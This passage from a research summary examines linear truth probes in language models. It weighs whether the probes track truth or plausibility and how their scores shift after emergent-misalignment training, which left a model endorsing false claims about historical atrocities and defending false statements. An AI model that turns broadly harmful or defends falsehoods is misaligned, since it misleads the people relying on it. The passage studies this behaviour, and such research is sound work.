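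Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may track coherence or likelihood, but they point out that the truth direction was almost perpendicular (cosine −0.003) to a direction separating what the characters would have believed from what they would have rejected. The two directions are therefore unlikely to be the same. This result is weaker evidence that plausibility has no effect on the truth probe, because poorly estimated directions tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway, and what a character would endorse is not the same as what sounds plausible in general.

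The probe's scores moved more after training that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data, such as bad medical advice, becomes harmful much more broadly. Scores for false statements that deny or endorse historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The model defended 56 percent of false claims from a wider range of topics and reasoned consistently from 82 percent. The researchers had to retrain the probe for this model because the cosine similarity between its truth direction and the original model's was only about 0.58.

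Probe scores were also related to behaviour in the role-playing models. The models defended statements one standard deviation below the mean probe score about 7 percent of the time, and statements one standard deviation above it about 27 percent of the time. This link could arise if the probe tracks truth, but also if it tracks likelihood, because a model that assigns a claim a higher probability is also more likely to repeat it when challenged.
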